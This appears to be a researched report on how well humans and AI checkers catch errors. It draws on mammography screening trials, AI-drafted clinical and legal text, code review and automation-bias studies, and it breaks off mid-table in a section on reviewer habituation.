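Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how an AI program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it. The table uses data from the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

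| AI score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | 208 | 14 |

(The software failed to score the remaining 1%, which went through standard double reading.)

Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to switch on the marks only after looking at the image themselves. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's verdict. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

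*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also covers the whole trial and adds two years of follow-up.

| | Double reading without AI | AI support |
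|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Consensus discussions | 1,958 | 2,023 |
| Recalls | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of cancer-free women not recalled (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

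Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, an increase of 76. They made 83 more recalls, with almost no change in false alarms.

The effect on escaped errors is less certain. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

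About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity doesn't depend on a fall in interval cancers. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 93 cases in the double-reading group and 82 in the AI group. If the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of 355 and 420, although randomisation should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers. Some of the additional 65 would probably have come to light only after the follow-up ended, some might never have caused harm, and chance may account for others. Finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

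Many of the extra detections appear to have been useful. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade kind that is most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89), though the researchers did not test that difference statistically.

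MASAI removed the second reader from most examinations and also gave the remaining radiologists AI scores and marks, so it does not show that second readers contribute nothing. Separating the effects of these two changes would require a third group in which two radiologists read every image with AI support. Such a group might have found still more cancers.

Lång and colleagues expected the AI's risk score to make radiologists less likely to recall women with low-risk images and more alert when the score was high. Radiologists were told to recall every woman whose image scored in the riskiest 1% or so, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they did not simply follow the AI. Lång and colleagues warn that people could rely on the AI more once they regard it as safe.

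### Swapping a radiologist for an AI vote

In MASAI, the AI advised the radiologists. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that tested AI as a separate reader. Two radiologists and an AI program from the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three found an image suspicious, it went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists could see everything the AI had flagged.

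All three read the same images, so the researchers could work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to discussion, and what happened to those women.

| Readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

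One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Adding a second radiologist to the one working with AI found eight more cancers but required 55,581 more readings, 1,030 more discussions and 160 more recalls, as the table shows. At one minute per reading, that is about 116 hours for each additional cancer. The second radiologist is clearly not redundant, and a health service might still decide to pay for one.

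Under "AI alone", two radiologists would still discuss each of the 3,162 images that the AI flagged, and the other 94% would get no human check. The radiologists flagged 23 cancers that the AI had passed as normal.

The consensus discussions make the comparison harder to interpret. Only the AI had flagged 1,898 of the images. Radiologists recalled 87 of those women (5%), compared with 40% when at least one radiologist had flagged the image. The AI probably raised more false alarms, but the women recalled after an AI-only flag had cancer more often (22% against 15%), which suggests that the discussions set a higher bar for these flags. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two radiologists had already cleared an image made participants more likely to dismiss it.

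If a hospital actually used one reader plus AI, the participants in its discussions would have only one colleague's verdict to compare with the AI's. They might then recall more women, and perhaps find more cancers, than the table indicates. The study also did not follow up the women whom the discussions cleared, so it cannot show how many cancers were missed.

### A German study that kept both readers

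PRAIM is the largest of these studies, but it didn't directly test removing a reader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where two radiologists read every examination. Each radiologist could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI. The "AI group" consisted of examinations for which at least one radiologist used it.

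The software tagged some examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" alert, which appeared if a radiologist cleared an image that the AI had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, leading to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.7 without it, and recalls were no more common with AI. The adjustment matters a great deal because the unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for images already tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This made the AI group look healthier, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

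Eisemann and colleagues modeled what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. Radiologists would have avoided 57% of readings, and the improvement in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations and recalled 1,905 women to do so, which is about 15,500 readings and 95 recalls for each cancer. But radiologists who saw the "normal" tag spent a median of only 16 seconds on an image, compared with 30 seconds for images without a tag or alert. They might have found more cancers if they had read the tagged images more carefully.

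### Halving the readings saves little working time

Cutting readings by 44% may save only a small share of a radiologist's working time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) uses staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway's screening programme. In 2024 the centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions. Reading each of about 247,000 examinations twice took the equivalent of 6.5 of those positions, or 9% of total working time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free about 3.3 positions, or 4.5% of working time.

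Even that is probably generous. The calculation allows one minute per reading, but the median reading in the programme's records took 25 seconds.

Hovda and colleagues assume that each recalled woman takes an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings. If using AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.8%, the additional recalls would use up all the time saved on reading. In MASAI, AI hardly changed the number of recalls, so most of the saving would remain. By the same assumptions, its 48,444 fewer readings would save about 807 hours, and its 83 additional recalls would take 83 hours.

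Other ways of using AI may not do as well. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations. When AI decided which images needed human readings, recalls fell by 11% and initial readings by 44% to 70%, with no loss of detection. When AI replaced one of two readers, recalls rose by an estimated 12%, with a range from a 10% fall to a 39% rise. Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a reader may just move the work to arbitration. Most of these studies were simulations using old records, which seldom show what would have happened to a woman whom only the AI flagged.

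*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32%, well below the 50% one might expect from halving the number of human readers. Settling disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader probably accounts for some of the difference.

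### What carries over from images to text

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats image tasks separately from open-ended ones, such as diagnosing a patient from their history. Among the image tasks, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have randomised trials. Those results may not hold for a language model that checks a report or a piece of code.

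One difference is how the checker was trained. Transpara's developers used images of more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, including earlier mammograms on which a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it, so the program could learn from human mistakes. A general language model that checks police narratives has probably never been trained on a comparable set of reports whose errors someone had identified from the footage.

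Mammography software also answers a single question with a score, so a hospital can choose the threshold that sends an image to a second reader. A language model can produce a score too, but an organisation would have to check real cases to learn what a score of 8 means. Even in screening, thresholds need continuing work. When Google's system ran at 12 NHS sites, the threshold needed resetting because the new images differed too much from the old ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that each programme should test an AI system locally before using it. The review supports using AI as a second reader or to sort images, but not to replace radiologists altogether.

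The most important difference between reading mammograms and checking text or code may be that no AI produced the mammogram. The radiologist and the program both examine the X-ray itself rather than each other's drafts. An AI that checks text or code is often reviewing work that a similar model wrote.

### A second extractor or a first drafter

In evidence reviews, it matters whether AI works separately from the human reviewer or goes first. Reviewers who summarise medical research have to copy data from each study, such as the number of patients and the size of an effect. Traditionally, two people do this independently and then settle any differences, as Ciurescu and colleagues did. An organisation could have AI replace the second person and work independently, with a human still settling differences, or have AI fill in the form first for one person to verify.

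Suppose a person and an AI separately fill in a form with 100 entries, and each gets 10 wrong, independently of the other. On average, they will both get only one entry wrong, and that error will go unnoticed only if their wrong answers match. They will disagree on 18 or 19 entries. If someone resolves those disagreements correctly, at most about one error will remain. If the AI fills in the form and a person who catches 60% of errors checks it, four will remain. The person would have to catch 90% to do as well.

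Verification should be faster, because nobody has to fill in the form from scratch. But the person sees the AI's answer before forming their own, and the circuit-board experiment showed that a robot's marks can make people overlook what it missed. Empty fields are a particular risk, because someone checking the entries may not search the study for a result that the AI failed to enter.

Separate extraction also has a weakness. If a table in the original study has a misleading heading, the person and the AI may both copy the wrong column. Their answers will then agree, so nobody will check them again.

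The review by Ciurescu and colleagues contains a small example of one automated check on another, although it used written rules rather than a language model. One set of rules sorted 1,743 research papers by the wording of their titles and abstracts and passed 151 for full reading. The researchers later wrote a second set, which relied mainly on the subject terms librarians assign to papers and passed 385.

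The two sets differed on 250 papers. The researchers examined these papers and found three eligible studies that the first set had missed. They had already found three more by searching reference lists, so the first set had missed six of the 26 studies in the final review. The second set was useful because it drew on different information; running the first set again would have produced the same 151 papers. The researchers examined about 83 papers for each new study they found, but they could settle most from the title, abstract and subject terms.

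### When the checker has the drafter's blind spots

Earlier calculations showed that two reviewers catch fewer errors than expected if they struggle with the same ones. Results from mammography help measure how far this applies to people and AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara. The older version, which MASAI used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the screening-detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers. The update made the AI better at recognising cancers that people already find, but did not improve its overall performance on those they miss.

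Part of the explanation is that some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier image. This is still a shared blind spot, because adding another reader, human or AI, doesn't help when the image doesn't show the cancer.

It can also make a pair of checkers look far better than they are. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists flagged 250 of the cancers found, the AI flagged 246, and both flagged 227. The earlier formula for estimating what two reviewers both missed gives about two. But in MASAI's double-reading group, there were 93 interval cancers for every 262 cancers that radiologists found at screening. At that rate, double reading without AI at the Stockholm hospital would be followed by about 89 interval cancers. Even if all 19 cancers that only the AI flagged would otherwise have become interval cancers, about 70 would remain. The hospitals may differ, but hardly by enough to explain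 the gap between 70 and two.

An AI that checks an AI draft could have a larger problem, because the mistakes left in the draft are ones the drafting model did not recognise while writing. If the same model reviews the draft, it may catch a slip, such as a dropped digit, on a fresh read. But if it misunderstood the request, it will probably do so again. A different company's model may help, though it could share many tendencies with the first if it learned from similar text.

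Suppose a batch of AI drafts contains 100 errors, of which 60 are slips and 40 are misunderstandings. An AI check by the same model catches 90% of the slips but 10% of the misunderstandings, leaving 42 errors, 36 of them misunderstandings. Repeating the check with the same catch rates would find about nine of those 42, while a person who finds half of each kind would catch 21.

The example also shows when AI can replace one of two people. If both people find half the errors and their misses are independent, 25 of the original 100 escape. With one AI check and one person, 21 escape. But if 70 of the errors are misunderstandings and 30 are slips, 33 escape the AI and the person. On these assumptions, replacing one person with AI lets more errors through whenever more than half of the errors are misunderstandings.

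An AI may be good at spotting an altered number but poor at noticing its own misreading, and tests with planted errors can miss this weakness. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, but those errors were planted. To test an AI checker on real errors, an organisation could collect AI drafts that people have already corrected, give the checker the uncorrected versions and count how many of the errors it flags.

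Lijo's result also suggests giving the checker something to compare the draft with. An AI that only rereads a police narrative can judge whether it sounds plausible, but with the recording it can also find plausible sentences that are false, even if the same model wrote them. It may still mishear a word that the drafting model misheard, in which case a person has to listen to the recording.

### Should every code change still need a human reviewer?

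Software teams are already deciding whether to let AI replace a human check. GitHub lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals, and at the company studied by He and colleagues, AI checks had become more common than human reviews.

One argument for ending mandatory human review is that it causes delays, even though many approvals involve little checking. Automated tests and AI checks can run on every change within minutes, and a team can often undo a faulty change quickly. People could use the time they now spend on review to decide what the software should do and write tests that would reveal a misunderstanding.

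Some arithmetic supports this for low-risk work. If 2% of changes are still defective after the tests and the AI check, and a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each change catches 40% of those defects, the reviewer spends about 31 hours reading for each defect caught. Many faults in an internal tool take far less time than that to fix after release. A fault that exposes customers' data could take far more, and reverting the change would not repair the harm.

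The main objection is that review keeps people informed about the system as well as catching defects. A developer who reads a colleague's change learns what the code now does and may later be able to repair it. Firms depend on that knowledge, since most reviews in Chen and Stratton's data went to someone who already knew the code. People get it by writing or reading code, so if agents do both, fewer people will understand each part of the system as staff leave and the code changes. The remaining people will then be worse at reviewing difficult changes and at telling when the AI has misunderstood what the software is for.

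The usual measures don't capture this benefit. A review that finds no defects can still teach the reviewer something, but it counts as wasted time if reviews are judged by hours per defect. The loss of knowledge could also take months to matter, perhaps until an outage that the AI cannot diagnose. A short trial that counted only bugs and merge times might therefore make dropping human review look better than it is.

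But people learn from review only if they read the code. Approving a change within minutes and without comment probably teaches the reviewer very little, and a developer who has to approve 20 changes in a morning may remember none of them. A weekly session in which engineers explain how part of the system works could teach them more in less time. The objection therefore applies mostly to teams whose reviewers still read the code closely.

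Teams can test which group they belong to. They could plant similar faults in a copy of the system, some in parts where people review every change and some in parts where only AI does, and time how long engineers take to find the cause of each. If human review keeps people informed, engineers should find the causes faster in the parts they review.

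## Which AI errors do reviewers catch, and which do they miss?

What a reviewer must do to find an error depends on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Example in a police report | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mistake | A sentence breaks off halfway | Read attentively |
| Plausible false statement | The passenger's words appear as the driver's | Compare each statement with the recording |
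| Invented source | The report cites a traffic law that does not exist | Look up the law |
| Omission | The report leaves out the driver's request for a doctor | Work out what the report should contain, then look for it |
| Sound answer to the wrong question | The report describes the speeding in detail, but the case turns on why the officer searched the car | Go back to what the report is for |

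These kinds overlap, and one error can fit two rows.

### Visible mistakes

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and mistaking a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

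In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one corrected all four. The misspelt name can't have been much easier to catch than the other errors, even though it was visible in the draft, because at least 13 physicians missed it too.

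Physicians who edited a draft had not necessarily checked it. For each faulty draft, at most nine physicians made no changes and at least 13 missed the error, so at least four must have changed something else and left the error in.

If additional physicians also missed two-thirds of the errors, each independently of the others, 44% would get past two physicians and 30% would get past three. The simulation was small, though, and had no comparison group that wrote replies without AI, so it doesn't show how many physicians would have missed the child's emergency anyway.

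Physicians in the simulation were also asked to edit AI drafts, which clinicians at work often ignore. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The simulation therefore probably overstates how often a faulty draft reaches a patient unchanged.

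Which errors a reviewer notices also depends on the reviewer's expertise. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which software transcribed as at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice the error immediately, but an assistant who checks letters for spelling might not.

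### Which drafts clinicians choose

Clinicians seem to avoid many of the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) analysed AI drafts for 1,570 real patient messages at Stanford Health Care. The drafts clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, while those they discarded averaged 0.69. Discarded drafts more often answered the patient's question incompletely, lacked empathy, contained another patient's data or greeted the patient by the wrong name.

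An AI checker counted these errors by reading each draft alongside the patient's message, details from the medical record and up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. The checker was unreliable when tested against a physician's independent labels for 100 of the drafts. It found 58% of the specific errors the physician recorded, and only 44% of the errors it flagged matched the physician's. It found no errors in about 80% of all 1,570 drafts, and an average of 3.3 errors per draft in the rest.

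These figures also describe which drafts clinicians chose rather than how well they corrected errors. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, and the figure of 0.27 counts errors in the AI's text before any edits, so they may have fixed some of those errors before sending. They may also have discarded some faulty drafts because they disliked the tone, without noticing the errors.

### Plausible false statements

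When a false statement sounds right, nothing about it prompts a reviewer to check it. To find such errors, reviewers have to check every statement that matters.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of respondents said they had encountered AI falsehoods, and more than half of those said the main sign was poor content quality. Respondents could report only the falsehoods they had noticed, and well-written ones lack that sign. Outdated advice, such as the vaccination advice in Biro's simulation, can also be hard to spot because it was once correct and may match what a physician remembers.

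*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three AI products that write notes from recorded consultations. Two of them described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A second reviewer can be much less likely than the first to catch this kind of error. The doctor who took the call knows that no examination took place, but a colleague who reads the note later sees an ordinary finding and has little chance of catching the error without the recording, or at least a record that the appointment was by phone.

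### Invented sources

Reviewers can usually find out whether a source exists by searching for it, but checking whether it supports the claim is harder. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that lawyers can check invented citations, misquotations and misstated rulings against the record. Some of these checks take much longer than others. For a brief with 30 citations, confirming that each case exists might take half an hour, at a minute per case, while reading the relevant part of each ruling might take five hours, at ten minutes per case. A reviewer who only confirms that the cases exist will miss every real case that the AI has misdescribed.

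Spot checks save less time than they seem to. If three of the 30 cases are invented, looking up five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one, and looking up ten has a 72% chance. Looking up all 30 takes half an hour, so a reviewer has little reason to skip it. Even so, some lawyers have filed invented cases in court.

### Omissions

An omission leaves the reviewer no suspicious passage to look up. The reviewer has to recall or work out what a complete draft would say and then notice what is missing. Some omissions are easy to see if the reviewer has something to compare the draft with, so *From Process to Evidence* seems to go too far in arguing that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

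In the Stanford messages, incomplete answers to the patient's question were 8.0 percentage points less common in used drafts than in discarded ones. A clinician can spot an unanswered question by looking back at the patient's message. But three other errors were slightly more common in used drafts: missing the need for urgent care (by 1.1 points), leaving out advice on when to seek further help (0.4) and failing to consider other diagnoses (0.3). The clinician has to think through the case independently to notice those omissions.

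The increases are too small to establish a pattern, since 1.1 percentage points represents fewer than two of the 132 drafts used. They might also be underestimates, because the AI checker may have missed many omissions.

Fox and colleagues tested how well AI checkers detect different errors in clinical notes. They took notes that matched the transcripts, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. An AI checker scored each flawed note and its clean version. Guessing would have put the flawed note lower in half the pairs. Across eight checker setups, the checker scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. The checker ran without extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what a model can do with more time.

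The checker did better when it had to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. Just asking it to look for missing information barely helped. The most sensitive version flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. That detection rate is still low, but none of the eight original setups could reliably tell a note with an omission from a complete one when given only one version of the note.

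In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a similar weakness. The best AI reviewer caught 71 of the errors, and all the AI systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

People may not share this weakness. Only five of the 20 physicians in Biro's simulation flagged the child's diabetic emergency, but physicians did about as badly on the factual errors. Fox and colleagues put the detection rate between a quarter and a third for both kinds. The simulation included only two errors of each kind, so it could easily have missed a difference. The patients' messages also described the symptoms, so a physician could have reached a diagnosis before reading the draft, which a reviewer who sees only a finished summary cannot do.

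Listing the important points before reading the draft helped the AI checker and might also help people. A doctor could read the patient's message, write down "possible clot, needs to be seen today", and then check whether the draft includes that. This takes longer than reading the draft first, and for a short message the doctor might as well write the reply themselves.

Researchers disagree about how common omissions are, partly because a short note is supposed to leave things out. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. *One note in three* (2026), their own audit of the three products, found that added and wrong information made up 63% of errors, so omissions made up at most 37%. That audit used a stricter test, and its panel confirmed only 6% of suspected omissions but 25% of suspected fabrications. Two reviewers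 may therefore notice the same gap and disagree about whether it is an error.

An omission also tends to be less serious than an invented sentence. O'Kane and colleagues report that 17% of omissions could have caused major harm if nobody corrected them, compared with 44% of invented sentences.

### A sound answer to the wrong question

A draft can cover its topic accurately and completely but still not do what the reader needs. In Biro's simulation, the reply about the child's illness gave generic advice on stomach viruses, which could have been reasonable for a child who had one. Checking each sentence against a medical textbook might not reveal the problem. The reviewer has to reread the patient's message and work out what the reply needs to address.

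Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study that used 146,000 conversations to compare AI drafts with physicians' replies. The AI drafts often left out follow-up questions that a physician would ask. A reviewer who starts from a fluent draft may not consider whether more information is needed before answering.

A similar error in software is code that correctly implements the wrong rule. For example, an aircraft part may need maintenance after a certain number of flying hours or flights, whichever comes first. A program that waits until both limits have passed will run without crashing, and its logic will look sound to anyone who doesn't know the rule. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions planted with this bug and four similar ones. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on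 the AI model and on whether a reader could infer the rule from the code.

Five bugs are far too few to estimate a general detection rate, and the reviewers were not human. But a person who doesn't know the maintenance rule would face the same problem, and so would a second person with the same training. Either of them could find the bug by comparing the code with a written specification.

### Bugs and security flaws in code

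*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs that people had caught before merging a change and an equal number that were discovered only afterwards. Counting only its top five findings for each change, the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 80% of the first group and 64% of the second. The bugs that people missed were harder for the AI too, but it still found most of them.

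The researchers calculate that people and AI together would catch 82% of the bugs. This assumes that people catch half, which is true in the dataset only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. If people caught 30% instead, the combined figure would be 75% at the same AI detection rates.

People and AI may also look for different things. *PROBE* (2026) found that open-source maintainers mostly fix bugs that cause visible failures or make a program behave differently from its description. AI agents more often report faulty arithmetic, wrong comparisons and other logic errors with subtle effects. The comparison covers bugs that maintainers fixed, and they may have noticed others they did not consider worth fixing.

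Security flaws are particularly easy to overlook because insecure code can do everything the user asked for. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Many didn't realise their code was insecure. The developers were checking their own solutions, not someone else's, and the researchers hadn't planted the flaws, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch them.

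### Highlights and confidence marks

If reviewers miss errors because nothing draws attention to them, marking suspicious passages should help. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment by MIT and Accenture, published in 2024, that tested this idea. In it, 140 research professionals at Accenture each wrote two company summaries with the help of ChatGPT's output (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*).

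One group saw plain text. A second saw possible falsehoods marked in orange and a blue list, below the text, of information from the prompt that the output had left out. A third saw all of this plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and other sources.

| | Omissions detected | Time compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | – |
| Possible errors and omissions marked | 54% | No significant difference |
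| Probably correct text marked as well | 48% | +43% on the first task, +61% on the second |

Marking text that was probably correct added a lot of time with no apparent benefit. The blue list helped so much because it made omissions visible. Participants still detected only about half of the omissions. Some may have ignored the list, and the researchers had deliberately left some errors unmarked to test attention.

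The results probably show the highlights at their best, because people helped to make them. The tool was hypothetical, and it compared the output with the prompt, so it would not have revealed anything the prompt's writer had forgotten to include. Participants with highlights did not report being more aware of what errors to look for, so the benefit may disappear once the highlights are removed.

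*SpanUQ* (2026) gives an idea of how reliable automatic marks are. It measures uncertainty by having an AI answer the same question several times and comparing the answers. People who didn't know the uncertainty scores then judged whether 2,000 passages were correct. Of the 291 passages with high uncertainty, 78% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of the other 1,709. A reviewer who checked only the high-uncertainty passages would read 15% of the text and encounter about 226 of the 373 wrong passages, or 61%. The other 147 were mostly false claims that the AI repeated consistently, and a reviewer might trust them more because they were unmarked. The study used a fairly small AI model and didn't test how reviewers would respond to the marks.

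Showing reviewers the source may work better than showing them a confidence score, because they can then check the claim. The AI assistant in the Los Angeles court experiment showed its sources, and the students who used it were faster and more accurate. But the experiment compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so the citations may account for only part of those gains.

Labelling work as AI-written can also change how people read it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to AI and showed the supposed prompt. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for complex passages, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more detailed inspection. The researchers did not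 score how many faults reviewers found, and the circuit-board experiment showed that people can look at an error without noticing it.

The prompt may have been more useful than the label. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers used the prompt, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Confidence marks provide neither, and they cannot reveal an omission because there is no text to mark.

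## When does human review become a rubber stamp?

Human review becomes a rubber stamp when reviewers are no more likely to reject a defective draft than a sound one, not merely when they miss many errors. This can happen for several reasons, and each needs its own remedy. For example, telling an overloaded reviewer to trust the AI less doesn't give them more time.

### Why reviewers stop catching errors

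Automation bias occurs when reviewers substitute the machine's answer for their own judgement. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this in 27 radiologists, who classified 40 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
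|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because the right suggestions presumably improved it. But even very experienced radiologists classified fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Habituation builds up over many drafts. Reviewers who keep finding no errors come to expect few, so they check less. That may be why people in the circuit-board experiment overlooked faults that the robot had left unmarked.

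Another possible cause is the *low-prevalence effect*, the tendency to miss targets because they are rare. People give up a search sooner when most of their searches find nothing. This can happen even when there is no machine to trust. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

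Other reviewers know how to check but don't have the time. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (2015), Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues asked five radiologists to read some CT scans at their normal speed and others twice as fast. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. The experiment was a small pilot without AI, but AI can create the same pressure by producing drafts faster than people can read them. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang write that they heard at an industry panel that one person can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while an expert needs hours to review it. Overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go". The article is a comment piece with no data on how often this happens.

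A reviewer may also spot a problem and approve the draft anyway, because someone senior wants it approved or because a rejection would change nothing. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues, 1966), an unfamiliar doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. All but one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let nurses consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Knowledge of the drug and support from colleagues may have made it easier to refuse, although the experiments differed in other ways.

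### A better AI with a less effective reviewer

Fewer errors can escape even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an AI makes errors in 100 of 1,000 drafts, and reviewers miss 16% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers did when one image in ten contained a tool. Reviewers would then let 16 flawed drafts through. If a better AI makes errors in only 10 of 1,000 drafts and reviewers miss 30% of them, they let 3 through.

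| | Older AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts in 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 84% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 84 | 7 |
| Errors that escape | 16 | 3 |

Even if reviewers approved everything the better AI wrote, they would miss 10 errors, fewer than the 16 they missed with the older AI. The number of missed errors increases only if the reviewers' miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. This can happen when the AI improves only slightly. For example, if its error rate falls from 10% to 8% while the miss rate rises from 16% to 25%, reviewers miss 20 errors instead of 16.

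The count also doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. If a better AI stops making spelling mistakes but still gives dangerous medical advice, the average error that gets past review could do more harm.

### How 400 reviewers changed

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) reported signs of habituation among people who review AI-written code. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people in the AIDev dataset, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. It compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

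| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
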